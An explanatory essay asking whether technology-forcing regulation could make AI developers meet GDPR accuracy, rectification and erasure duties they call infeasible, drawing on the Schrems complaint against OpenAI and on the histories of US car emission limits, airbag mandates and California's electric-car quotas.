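# Can regulation force AI developers to build capabilities they say are infeasible?

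## What technology-forcing rules are and which AI duties are in dispute

In April 2024 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to his country's data protection authority that OpenAI's ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. He had asked OpenAI to stop this, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company told him it was impossible.

The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, but one company says it cannot comply. When faced with similar claims in the past, mostly over pollution and car safety, legislators have more than once ordered an industry to deliver a result and left it to find the means, which it sometimes did. Whether the same approach could work on AI developers depends partly on the law and partly on what language models can be made to do.

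### Rules that run ahead of the technology

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet when the rule is adopted. The usual example is the US Congress's 1970 order to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90% by 1975. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was not clear how carmakers would do this. The order led to the catalytic converter. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe the economic purpose of such rules as making producers bear costs, such as those of dirty air, that their products would otherwise impose on other people.

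A technology-following rule takes effect only once someone has demonstrated a working technology. The National Research Council notes that Europe set its car-emission rules this way, requiring a new control device only after it had succeeded on the American market. Los Angeles County had taken the same approach in the 1950s. When Kenneth Hahn, a county supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold there, the county's lawyers advised that any such requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on sale.

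Definitions differ on how far beyond existing technology a technology-forcing rule may go. Gerard and Lave's definition asks only that existing technology cannot meet the standard. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, gives the mild example of a refrigerator efficiency requirement slightly beyond what present models achieve. The National Research Council requires evidence that the technology has already worked in an experiment or a pilot, even if nobody has developed it for wide commercial use. Its own account of the 1970 law fits that definition rather loosely. Under the council's definition, an AI duty that researchers have met on a small experimental model, but never on a commercial one, would count as technology-forcing, while a duty that nobody has met on any model would be more ambitious than the definition allows.

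Litigants have also argued in court over the line between the two types of rule. In a case about limits on emissions from paints and coatings, an industry association told the California Supreme Court that a technology is "available" only if it exists, or is ready to assemble, on the day the regulator sets the standard. The regulator answered that it could count on technology that would be ready by the compliance deadline.

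A performance standard sets a required result, such as a maximum number of grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and lets the firm choose the method. A technology standard prescribes the method, such as a particular carbon capture system for a power plant. A technology-forcing rule more or less has to be a performance standard, since a legislator can hardly prescribe a device that nobody has built. A suspension clause lets the regulator postpone a standard if stated conditions hold. Under the clause in the 1970 car law, manufacturers could get a one-year delay by showing, among other things, that they had tried in good faith and that effective technology was still not available.

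The GDPR fits these terms awkwardly. When the EU adopted it in 2016, a company with an ordinary customer database could comply using existing technology, since a clerk could correct a wrong date by editing the record. The duty of accuracy dates back to a 1995 EU law. The GDPR sets no future deadline for chatbots and has no suspension clause. Strictly speaking, its rules were not technology-forcing when the EU adopted them. They began to work that way in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which by the company's own account could not fully meet them. American carmakers had about five years' notice, while OpenAI had either none or, counting from the 1995 law, 27 years.

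The two sides of the Schrems dispute disagree about whether technical limits restrict the duty. In its *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026 version), OpenAI promises to consider correction requests in the light of "applicable law and the technical capabilities of our models", which treats the duty as if it were technology-following. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at Schrems's organisation noyb, argues that if a system cannot produce accurate results, nobody may use it to generate data about individuals.

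### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The general duty of accuracy requires the controller to keep the personal data it handles correct and up to date, whether or not anyone complains. Under the right to rectification (Article 16), a person can ask the controller to correct inaccurate data about them, and it must do so without undue delay. Under the right to erasure (Article 17), a person can ask the controller to delete their data, and it must do so in the cases the law lists.

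The duties of accuracy, rectification and erasure require different things of a chatbot. Accuracy covers every statement about every person, including the many who will never find out what the chatbot says about them. Rectification may involve correcting only a single date. Erasure can apply to true data, so the developer of a model that never made a mistake would still have to deal with it.

Lawyers have not settled whether a false sentence from a chatbot is personal data. In the October 2026 analysis *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen says it depends on whether the sentence comes across as fiction or fact.

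### How a language model comes to state something false

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that continues text. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes how OpenAI made two such models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output.

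In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early predictions are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, together written w, to raise P(next token | tokens so far; w) for the token that actually came next. Over millions of sentences, words like "right", "around" and "back" become the most probable completions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were pre-trained on trillions of words, more than 99% of them from publicly accessible websites.

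Fine-tuning comes afterwards. People write examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's own answers to the same question, and training adjusts the weights again to favor the answers they preferred. When a user asks a question, the system converts it into tokens, computes probabilities for the next token, picks one (often but not always the most likely), adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

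Whatever the model has retained about Max Schrems is spread across billions of weights that also serve for everything else the model does, so there is no record for him with a field for his date of birth. In that sense, the weights are not a database. OpenAI's further claim that its models keep no copies of their training data is too strong. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have got models to reproduce personal data from their training text word for word or nearly so, and OpenAI concedes in another explainer that its models may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. A model can also fail to retain something that was in its training text. The survey concludes that finding out what a model holds about a person requires testing the model, because searching the training data will not reveal it.

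A language model can give a false date of birth even if its training text contains no false dates. The text includes a vast number of biographies in which "was born on" comes just before a date, and the model learns that pattern thoroughly. If a person's date of birth appears rarely or never in the text, the model still produces a date, in the same confident form as a correct one. No step in the procedure described so far looks the date up. People call a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact a hallucination.

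Some false statements come from the training data, since OpenAI trained on forums and social media, which are full of untrue claims about people. But the worst cases seem to be inventions, which could continue even if a developer corrected every error in the training data. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, the murders were fabricated, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were correct.

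### Where a developer could meet the duties

A developer can delete or mask a person's data in the training text before training begins. OpenAI now masks names, telephone numbers and similar details in its pre-training text, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). This improves accuracy only by preventing errors that the model would have copied from its training data. It does not rectify or erase anything in a model already in use, because that model's weights stay the same. People must wait until a new model replaces it. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, each about two years after adding it to ChatGPT. A two-year wait is hard to reconcile with the requirement to rectify or erase data "without undue delay".

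A developer can also change the model's weights. The most thorough way is to retrain the model from scratch on corrected data, which works for both rectification and erasure but is very expensive. Researchers are working on cheaper methods, called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning leaves the model as if it had never been trained on the data, while approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model to suppress the data's influence, without that guarantee. For rectification, developers can use model editing, which changes a few weights so that the model outputs a different fact.

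Developers can also use an output filter, which blocks or changes answers without changing the model's weights. OpenAI has mostly relied on this method. When someone requests deletion, it puts their details on a blocklist and filters them out of future training. It also uses the blocklist for errors it cannot correct. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that OpenAI does so only when it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which puts people with common names at a disadvantage. A developer can also train the model to decline to answer when it is not confident enough, or have it search the web and answer from what it finds. Such measures may be enough for accuracy, since the harm comes from what users read. Blocking a wrong date only partly satisfies rectification, because the right date does not replace it. Blocking is even weaker as erasure because,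 as Grasshoff and colleagues point out, the data remain in the model.

Finally, the developer can stop offering the product, or the part of it that answers questions about private individuals, just as a carmaker that could not meet the limits could stop selling cars. When a developer calls a duty impossible, it means that it cannot comply while selling roughly the same chatbot. Compliance is nearly always possible if the developer is willing to withdraw the product. The exception is a model whose weights the developer has released for anyone to download. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and Meta has no practical way to recall them.

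### Three meanings of "infeasible"

A feasibility claim is a regulated firm's statement about whether, when or at what cost it could comply. Such claims tend to combine points that need different evidence. For example, OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that removing all personal information from training text was neither feasible nor desirable, because models must learn how such information fits into a sentence. The claim that removal is undesirable concerns the quality of the product and is not evidence that removal is impossible.

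Sometimes "infeasible" means impossible in principle, so that no method could work, whatever the engineers' skill or budget. One working example is enough to refute such a claim. Only a proof can establish it, and the proof holds only under its premises. For example, a proof might show that any system which answers every question must answer some of them wrongly. That proof would not apply to a system that may decline to answer, and a law on accuracy does not require a chatbot to answer everything.

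More often, "infeasible" means that nobody yet knows how. OpenAI made this kind of claim when it argued that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research", which noyb quoted when it filed the Schrems complaint, and when it told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model is not currently feasible. Such claims should be judged on a record of attempts that shows who tried, how hard, on models of what size, and with what result. A successful demonstration would disprove the firm's claim, but failed attempts cannot fully prove it, and the claim can go out of date. In 2024 OpenAI said that it could not block Schrems's date of birth without blocking everything else about him. By May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reported, the company had developed a way to block single details about a public figure.

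The remaining meaning of "infeasible" is that the firm could comply, but only at too high a cost or with too much damage to the product. When the duty is to delete one person's data, which meaning applies depends on the method. Nobody knows a general way to remove the data cleanly from a finished model. OpenAI certainly knows how to retrain the model without the data, so the objection to that method is its cost. Unlearning can also damage the model. Grasshoff and colleagues cite studies in which a model's performance fell, possibly exponentially, as researchers removed more data.

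Claims about cost and damage are in one way the easiest to check, because they depend on computing bills and on test scores before and after the change, but the firm holds most of those numbers. OpenAI refused the Canadian investigators' request to examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The investigators relied instead on the company's written submissions, interviews with its staff, published material and their own tests of the chatbot as ordinary users.

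## How the 1970 US car emission limits produced the catalytic converter

Before Congress set emission limits that carmakers could not yet meet, California spent several years waiting for working technology before requiring it. A 1960 state law created a board to test devices that clean car exhaust, and carmakers did not have to fit one until a year after the board had approved at least two. According to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009), the state required two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly. The board also considered each device's price and durability, and whether its maker was financially sound.

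### Why the two-device rule rewarded silence

Carmakers had reason not to show the board a working system, because doing so would bring the whole industry closer to an expense that few customers would willingly pay for. In March 1964 they told the state that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. Three months later the board approved three catalytic converters and an afterburner, all from independent firms. The approvals made controls compulsory on 1966 models. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit their own systems to 1966 models after all.

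The carmakers had started work on those systems before that summer. Chrysler's engineers concluded in March 1962 that they could meet the California limits by adjusting the fuel mixture and ignition timing, and in 1963 the company began putting the package on 1,000 cars for Californians to try. According to *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline on the car history website Ate Up With Motor, this annoyed the other carmakers, who expected every firm to announce and adopt pollution controls on the same date. In January 1964 a committee of their trade association resolved to aim for 1967. According to an internal memo that March, which used the phrase "holding the line", the companies would probably have to say that there was "not enough engineering time" to fit converters to 1966 models if the board approved two of them.

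So the carmakers had drafted their claim about feasibility before they knew which devices it would cover. The claim was not wholly false, because a package that worked on 1,000 Chryslers was not yet a system for every engine on sale, and even in August the carmakers left out some 1966 models, citing limits on tooling and supply. But they had chosen the 1967 date together, and engineering does not explain that choice.

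The independent inventors had paid for the research that triggered the rule, but they sold nothing, and no carmaker ever used any of their four devices on a new car. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, found that only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the independents' devices, while those of General Motors, Ford and American Motors cost the same, so price does not obviously explain the carmakers' choice. Many of the independents left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

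California did not get especially clean cars either. The state board tested 532 cars from the 1966 model year and found that more than half exceeded an emission limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which the state did not yet restrict, had gone up. The carmakers blamed poor maintenance.

### The antitrust case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It accused them of conspiring since as early as 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. The case centered on a 1955 agreement to share emission technology without charging royalties. This sharing, together with a common launch date, left each firm with little to gain from being first.

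The case never came to trial because a judge approved a settlement in October 1969. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge sealed the grand jury evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed his judgment the following March. The public knows about the 1964 memo only because a congressman, Phillip Burton, put a confidential Justice Department memorandum into the *Congressional Record* in 1971. The Justice Department memorandum is a prosecutor's selection of the evidence, which no court ever tested.

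The settlement ended the sharing agreement. It also barred the companies from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, a study of the period based on federal records and interviews, Vinsel argues that this created an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. On this account, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, had to find out for itself through technical assessments and a series of hearings between 1972 and 1975.

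This argument is more convincing about what the carmakers knew about each other than about what the regulator knew. Those two bans did not stop a company from telling the EPA about its own work. The settlement also banned joint statements, which made it harder for the industry to give the agency an agreed account of what was impossible.

### What Congress ordered

By 1970 politicians were competing to be tough on the carmakers. President Nixon proposed a 90% cut in emissions as a research target for 1980. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the legislation in Congress, answered with a bill that made the cut compulsory by 1975. He told the Senate that its first responsibility was not "the making of technological or economic judgments" but to establish what people's health required, even if industry had to do what seemed impossible. Chrysler's head of emission control, Charles Heinen, had taken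 the opposite view in a 1969 paper, "We've done the job—What's next?", which estimated that further reductions would cost the country $10 billion.

Muskie's version became law at the end of 1970 as amendments to the Clean Air Act. From the 1975 model year, a new car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, a tenth of what the 1970 rules allowed. From 1976, the limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.4 grams per mile. Each car had to stay within these limits for 50,000 miles. The maker faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them, so 100,000 such cars could have cost it $1 billion. The EPA would decide whether to grant a one-year delay under the suspension clause.

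The law gave manufacturers only about three and a half years to change every model they sold. *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) estimates that developing and launching a vehicle took two and a half to seven years even with known technology, and that most manufacturers could change only one model range at a time.

### The suppliers contradict their customers

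By early 1972 five companies had applied for the one-year delay: General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo. At the EPA's hearings that spring, the carmakers said the technology was not available for mass production. Several catalyst makers disagreed. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, said it had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason it should not last for 50,000.

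Engelhard's device was an oxidation catalyst, a canister full of ceramic material coated with platinum or a similar metal. As exhaust passes through it, hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen on the metal's surface and become water and carbon dioxide. Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals firm, had also shown the EPA test results that met the 1975 limits.

Ford, which was developing the converter with Engelhard, replied that the test car had run on lead-free petrol and a special oil, and that drivers would be able to buy neither in 1975. The objection was serious because refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and lead coats the catalyst until it no longer works. In 1957 the industry's own engineers had thought it more practical to develop a lead-resistant catalyst than to take the lead out of petrol. Ford was right about the petrol on sale in 1972, but the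 government had some control over what filling stations would sell in 1975. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol for new cars with converters.

William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the delay. Later in 1972, Engelhard announced that its converter had completed the full 50,000 miles, but Ford objected that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out. Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Ruckelshaus doubted that Chrysler had made a good-faith effort. Chrysler spent 10 to 16% as much on emissions research as General Motors and Ford did, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

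In December 1972 the EPA certified that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. The engine burned a fuel-rich mixture in one part of the cylinder and a lean one in the rest, which left less fuel unburned. Ford and Chrysler had bought licenses to build it, which made it awkward for them to keep saying the limits could not be met.

Engelhard could make its point because anyone can buy a car, fit a converter and measure the exhaust. Outsiders cannot do the same with an AI model whose developer keeps the weights private. The nearest equivalent is to show that a method works on another model, and the developer can always answer that its own model is different.

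### Postponements and the oxidation catalyst

The carmakers sued for a delay, and in February 1973 an appeals court sent the matter back to the EPA. That April the agency postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by a year, and in July it did the same for nitrogen oxides. But to push carmakers towards converters, it set interim limits for 1975 that were about half those for 1974, and stricter still in California.

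Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, but General Motors undercut them. Its officials testified that converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to pay back their $150 price, because engineers could tune an engine for efficiency if a converter cleaned the exhaust. The company had its own reasons to take this position, since its 1974 cars had the worst fuel consumption of any American maker's and, by one outside estimate, it had already spent about $215 million on converters. Congress left the interim limits in place. General Motors put oxidation catalysts on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75% and Ford on 70%.

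In 1975 the EPA granted another one-year delay, this time because it was concerned that converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulfates, which did not happen. In 1977 Congress rewrote the schedule. The table compares the original plan with what followed, using figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Pollutant | Car without controls (grams per mile) | Limit planned in 1970 | Planned model year | Model year it took effect |
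|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 90 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for about a third of cars in 1981 and 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 (1.0 from 1981) |

Carmakers were selling cars with catalytic converters in the year Congress had named, but they met the three emission limits five, six and eighteen years late.

### The three-way catalyst

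Nitrogen oxides took longest to control because high engine temperatures increase them while reducing the other pollutants. Heat makes nitrogen combine with oxygen, but it also helps the engine burn fuel more completely, which reduces hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Carmakers had been lowering the temperature by feeding some exhaust back into the engine and delaying the spark, but both measures increased fuel consumption and reduced power.

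Chemists had known for some years that a catalyst containing rhodium as well as platinum could remove all three pollutants. But it works well only when the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. With more air, it stops breaking down nitrogen oxides, and with less, it stops removing carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Engineers solved this with a feedback loop. A sensor in the exhaust measures oxygen, and a small computer uses the readings to continually correct the amount of fuel going into the cylinders.

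Universal Oil Products, another catalyst maker, proposed a three-way converter in 1973. In early 1975 a General Motors vice-president still called the idea "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California's air regulator announced that it had tested a Volvo with a three-way converter. Allowing for 50,000 miles of wear, the car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, within all the limits Congress had originally set. It also used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models.

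Volvo was one of the five companies that had asked for a delay in 1972. Dexter says it changed course for business reasons: Swedish wages were soaring, the krona was rising against the dollar, and the company needed something to justify its prices in America. Volvo was also too small to expect much from lobbying Congress. Other companies supplied most of the technology, including Engelhard, which provided the catalyst, and the German firm Bosch, which provided the sensor and the fuel injection.

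Industry critics pointed out that the California test was easier than the federal one, that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that the system depended on expensive fuel injection, and that nobody had made it work on engines with more than four cylinders. Each objection had merit, but engineers dealt with most of these problems within a few years. Congress was debating the limits when the Volvo's results came out, and Dexter thinks the car probably did much to keep the limits strict. By the beginning of 1978, General Motors had decided to put three-way catalysts on all its cars from the 1981 model year.

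### When research pays

A simple formula helps to explain why the same industry stalled in 1964 and spent heavily in the 1970s. Suppose that a carmaker must decide whether to pay for research that would let it comply. Let q be the chance, as the firm sees it, that the government will really enforce the rule, L the loss it would suffer if caught without a compliant car, and R the cost of the research. The firm should invest if

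q × L > R

If L is $500 million and R is $100 million, q must exceed 100/500, or 0.2. A government can try to raise L by threatening enormous fines, but that may lower q, because a threat to ruin the country's largest industry is hard to believe. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned in the 1970s that the standards could stop all American car production. If he was right, carmakers had reason to doubt that the standards would ever take effect.

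The value of q depends on what the other firms do. Tao and colleagues point out that if every carmaker fails, the government might have to exempt them all, because it could not close down the whole industry. If a firm puts q at 0.1 in that case, its expected loss is $50 million, and spending $100 million on research is not worthwhile. If a rival succeeds, the government can punish the firms that failed without stopping all car sales. That raises q to perhaps 0.6 and the expected loss to $300 million, so the research is worth paying for. Tao and colleagues compare the carmakers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating with the others, whatever they do. The invented figures here give a slightly different game, because a firm does best to hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same, and to invest only if it doubts them. An agreement to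 announce everything on the same date is a good way to remove that doubt.

A supplier, like a rival carmaker, can show a regulator that a limit is achievable. California's rule did not take effect until two devices had been approved, and independent manufacturers developed the devices that met this condition. In the 1970s, carmakers would buy converters from Engelhard and Johnson Matthey only if the government kept its limits, so both suppliers had a strong incentive to tell the EPA what their converters could do.

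The law can also raise q. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, summarize an argument by Gerard and Lave that carmakers took the EPA seriously because it depended on Congress to delay the deadlines, whereas the car safety agency could postpone its own rules. Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a black box. The formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that the research will work. If the research has only a probability p of working, the condition becomes p × q × L > R, and the firm needs a q above 0.4 when p is one half. If p is close to zero, even certain enforcement may not produce the technology.

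### What the standards achieved

The most thorough study of the results is *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023). It uses emission tests for nearly every new car and light truck model sold in the United States from 1972 to 2020, with many going back to 1957, and 65 million tests of used vehicles. New vehicles now emit over 99% less air pollution per mile than when regulation began in the 1960s. The used vehicles, including some that roadside sensors measured in traffic, followed similar patterns, which suggests that the drop is not just a result of carmakers cheating on emission tests, as Volkswagen and others have done.

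Engines might have become cleaner without regulation as materials and electronics improved. To separate the effect of the limits from that of general progress, Jacobsen and colleagues compared emissions under limits that differed between California and the rest of the country, and by vehicle type, pollutant and model year. Emissions fell most where and when the limits tightened, whereas general progress should have reduced them at much the same pace whatever the limit. A 10% stricter limit was associated with 5 to 10% lower emissions, which implies that the standards caused between half and all of the decline. The result held when the researchers accounted for petrol prices, fuel-economy rules and compulsory inspections.

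Half a century of successive standards produced the 99%, so only part of it is due to the 1970 law. Still, the researchers got similar results for the first group of standards, which covered model years 1968 to 1993, and for the later ones.

They also found that the standards were not cost-effective, meaning that other policies could have cut pollution by as much for less money. Most of the pollution now comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards barely affect. Stricter limits on new cars make this slightly worse by raising the price of new cars, so people keep their old ones longer. The researchers estimate that annual registration fees based on how much a vehicle pollutes would bring gains of around $300 billion, mostly by getting old cars scrapped. Still, the benefits of the standards in force between 2004 and 2016 were 10 to 15 times their costs.

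Patents are more direct evidence of whether the rules produced inventions. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) compares each firm's emission-control patents from 1970 to 1998 with the strictness of the standards over the same period. It concludes that the standards induced innovation and that American firms became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals. It presents this as support for the Porter hypothesis, the idea that well-designed regulation can prompt enough innovation to pay for itself. Patent counts cannot settle that, because they don't measure the value of the inventions or the cost of complying. They are also a poor predictor of which company will risk selling a new device first. The first to sell the three-way catalyst was a Swedish company with about 10,000 cars to sell.

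## Why other mandates slipped or failed

American carmakers put catalytic converters on their 1975 models to meet emission limits. They had orders to fit airbags that year too, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave compare the two rules because both applied to the same companies and began at about the same time. The government proposed the airbag rule in 1969, and Congress set the emission limits in 1970. Gerard and Lave argue that airbags were no more complex or expensive than catalytic converters, and that the outcomes differed because of politics and how each agency carried out its rule.

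### Airbags and three changes of policy

The Department of Transportation wanted cars to have passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, because so few people wore seat belts. It mainly had in mind the airbag, which inflates when a sensor detects a sudden stop. Lee and colleagues explain that the rule was a performance standard limiting the injuries to a 5-foot-9 dummy when a car hit a barrier head-on at up to 30 miles per hour. The final version, issued in 1970, gave carmakers until July 1973 to protect people in the front seats.

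General Motors had working airbags by then. It field-tested them in 1,000 Chevrolets from the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 sensor systems. It offered the bags as an option on some later models, but only about 10,000 buyers chose them. The company dropped the program and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

In 1972 the department moved the deadline to August 1975. In the meantime, carmakers could instead fit seat belts with an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until people buckled up. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it so much that Congress banned it in 1974. Congress also gave itself a veto over future passive-restraint rules.

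*Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, a Supreme Court opinion by Justice White (1983), describes how three transportation secretaries reversed the policy in five years. In 1976 William Coleman suspended the rule. He found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars first. In 1977 his successor, Brock Adams, canceled the trial and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. In 1981 Andrew Lewis reopened the question, citing the carmakers' economic difficulties. That October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of his department, repealed the rule.

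None of these reversals depended on whether airbags worked. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it still considered airbag technology sound when it repealed the rule. Carmakers deciding in 1977 whether to invest had to guess whether the next government would keep the rule, and any that guessed it wouldn't were right.

NHTSA's official reason for the repeal was how carmakers planned to comply. The rule was a performance standard, so they could install either airbags or automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers had chosen the weakest device the rule allowed. They planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion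 and might save few lives.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily in repealing the rule, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. The Court sent the matter back for a better explanation but did not order anyone to install airbags, so a determined agency might have supplied that explanation and repealed the rule again.

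Instead, the department issued a new rule in July 1984. It required passive restraints in 10% of cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all cars from September 1989, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a history of the airbag program. Automatic belts still counted as passive restraints. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat belt laws in time, so carmakers had one more reason to wait. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all cars made after September 1997 and all light trucks a year later. Counting from 1969, passive restraints took 20 years to become compulsory in every new car, and airbags took 28.

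By then the law was partly following the market. Chrysler began making airbags standard in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. Lee and colleagues cite a history of the subject that gives more credit to customers' growing willingness to pay for safety than to regulation. The two causes are hard to separate because the 1984 rule took effect in the same years.

Lee and colleagues' own evidence suggests that even this unsteady regulation encouraged invention. They counted 6,357 car safety patents from 1968 to 1998, three times as many as for emission control, and found that firms patented more after the cost of complying with safety rules rose. Patenting fell in the 1980s, when the government was hostile to regulation, and recovered in the 1990s. The airbag mandate may therefore have failed mostly at getting a known device into cars.

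According to the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, NHTSA lost so often in court that by the mid-1980s it had largely given up making rules and concentrated on recalling defective vehicles. When Congress pushed it back to rulemaking from 1991, the agency mostly required carmakers to put existing technology in more vehicles.

### The people early airbags killed

An airbag has to fill before the occupant hits the steering wheel, so it inflates with great force, especially at the start. Someone sitting a few inches away is hit with the full force. The original test used a dummy the size of an average man, so carmakers had no legal reason to find out what the bag would do to a child or a short woman close to it.

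NHTSA confirmed the first airbag death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. By January 2008 it had confirmed 284 airbag deaths, according to its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008). The dead included 180 children, 28 of them in rear-facing child seats. Most of these deaths happened in minor or moderate crashes that people would normally survive.

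The agency estimates that airbags saved 27,022 people between 1987 and mid-2008, or about 95 for each confirmed death they caused. Among front passengers alone, airbags saved an estimated 4,896 people and killed 193, or about 25 saved for each death. Nearly all the passengers killed were children.

From 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use a gentler test so that they could quickly reduce the force of airbags. NHTSA's 2000 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, reports 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles for 1998 models in their first 27 months on the road, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models. Part of the fall came from parents moving their children to the back seat. The 2000 rule added test dummies representing small women and children. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year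 2004 or later.

Coleman's trial might not have revealed the danger 15 years earlier. At the death rate of the 1996 and 1997 models, a fleet of 500,000 cars would have had perhaps one or two such deaths, and investigators might not have recognized a pattern. Tests with smaller dummies would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

### California's electric-car quotas

Carmakers could have sold airbags at any time after 1973, but in 1990 they could not build an electric car that went far enough on a charge at a price many people would pay. That September, the California Air Resources Board nevertheless required 10% of the cars that the seven largest carmakers made for California to be zero-emission by 2003. According to the board's *Updated Informative Digest*, which covers the history of the quotas up to 2003, the rule did not name a technology, but everyone expected battery cars. A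 carmaker that fell short could buy credits from one with a surplus.

General Motors had helped bring this about. In January 1990 it showed a prototype electric car, the Impact, and that spring it announced that it would put the car into production.

The California Air Resources Board revised the quotas repeatedly. The table is based on the board's documents, including its *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), and, for 2008, on a report in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* (2008).

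| Year of decision | What carmakers then had to do |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Make 2% of cars zero-emission from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing before 2003, then 10% |
| 1998 | 10% from 2003, but very clean petrol cars could supply up to 6 of the 10 points |
| 2001 | 10% from 2003, rising to 16% by 2018, with hybrids and similar cars allowed to supply another 2 points at first |
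| 2003 | Start in 2005, or choose an alternative path, expected to yield 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008, 2,500 in 2009–2011 and 25,000 in 2012–2014 |
| 2008 | Sell 7,500 electric and fuel-cell cars by 2014 |
| 2022 | Make all new cars and light trucks zero-emission by 2035, with plug-in hybrids counting |

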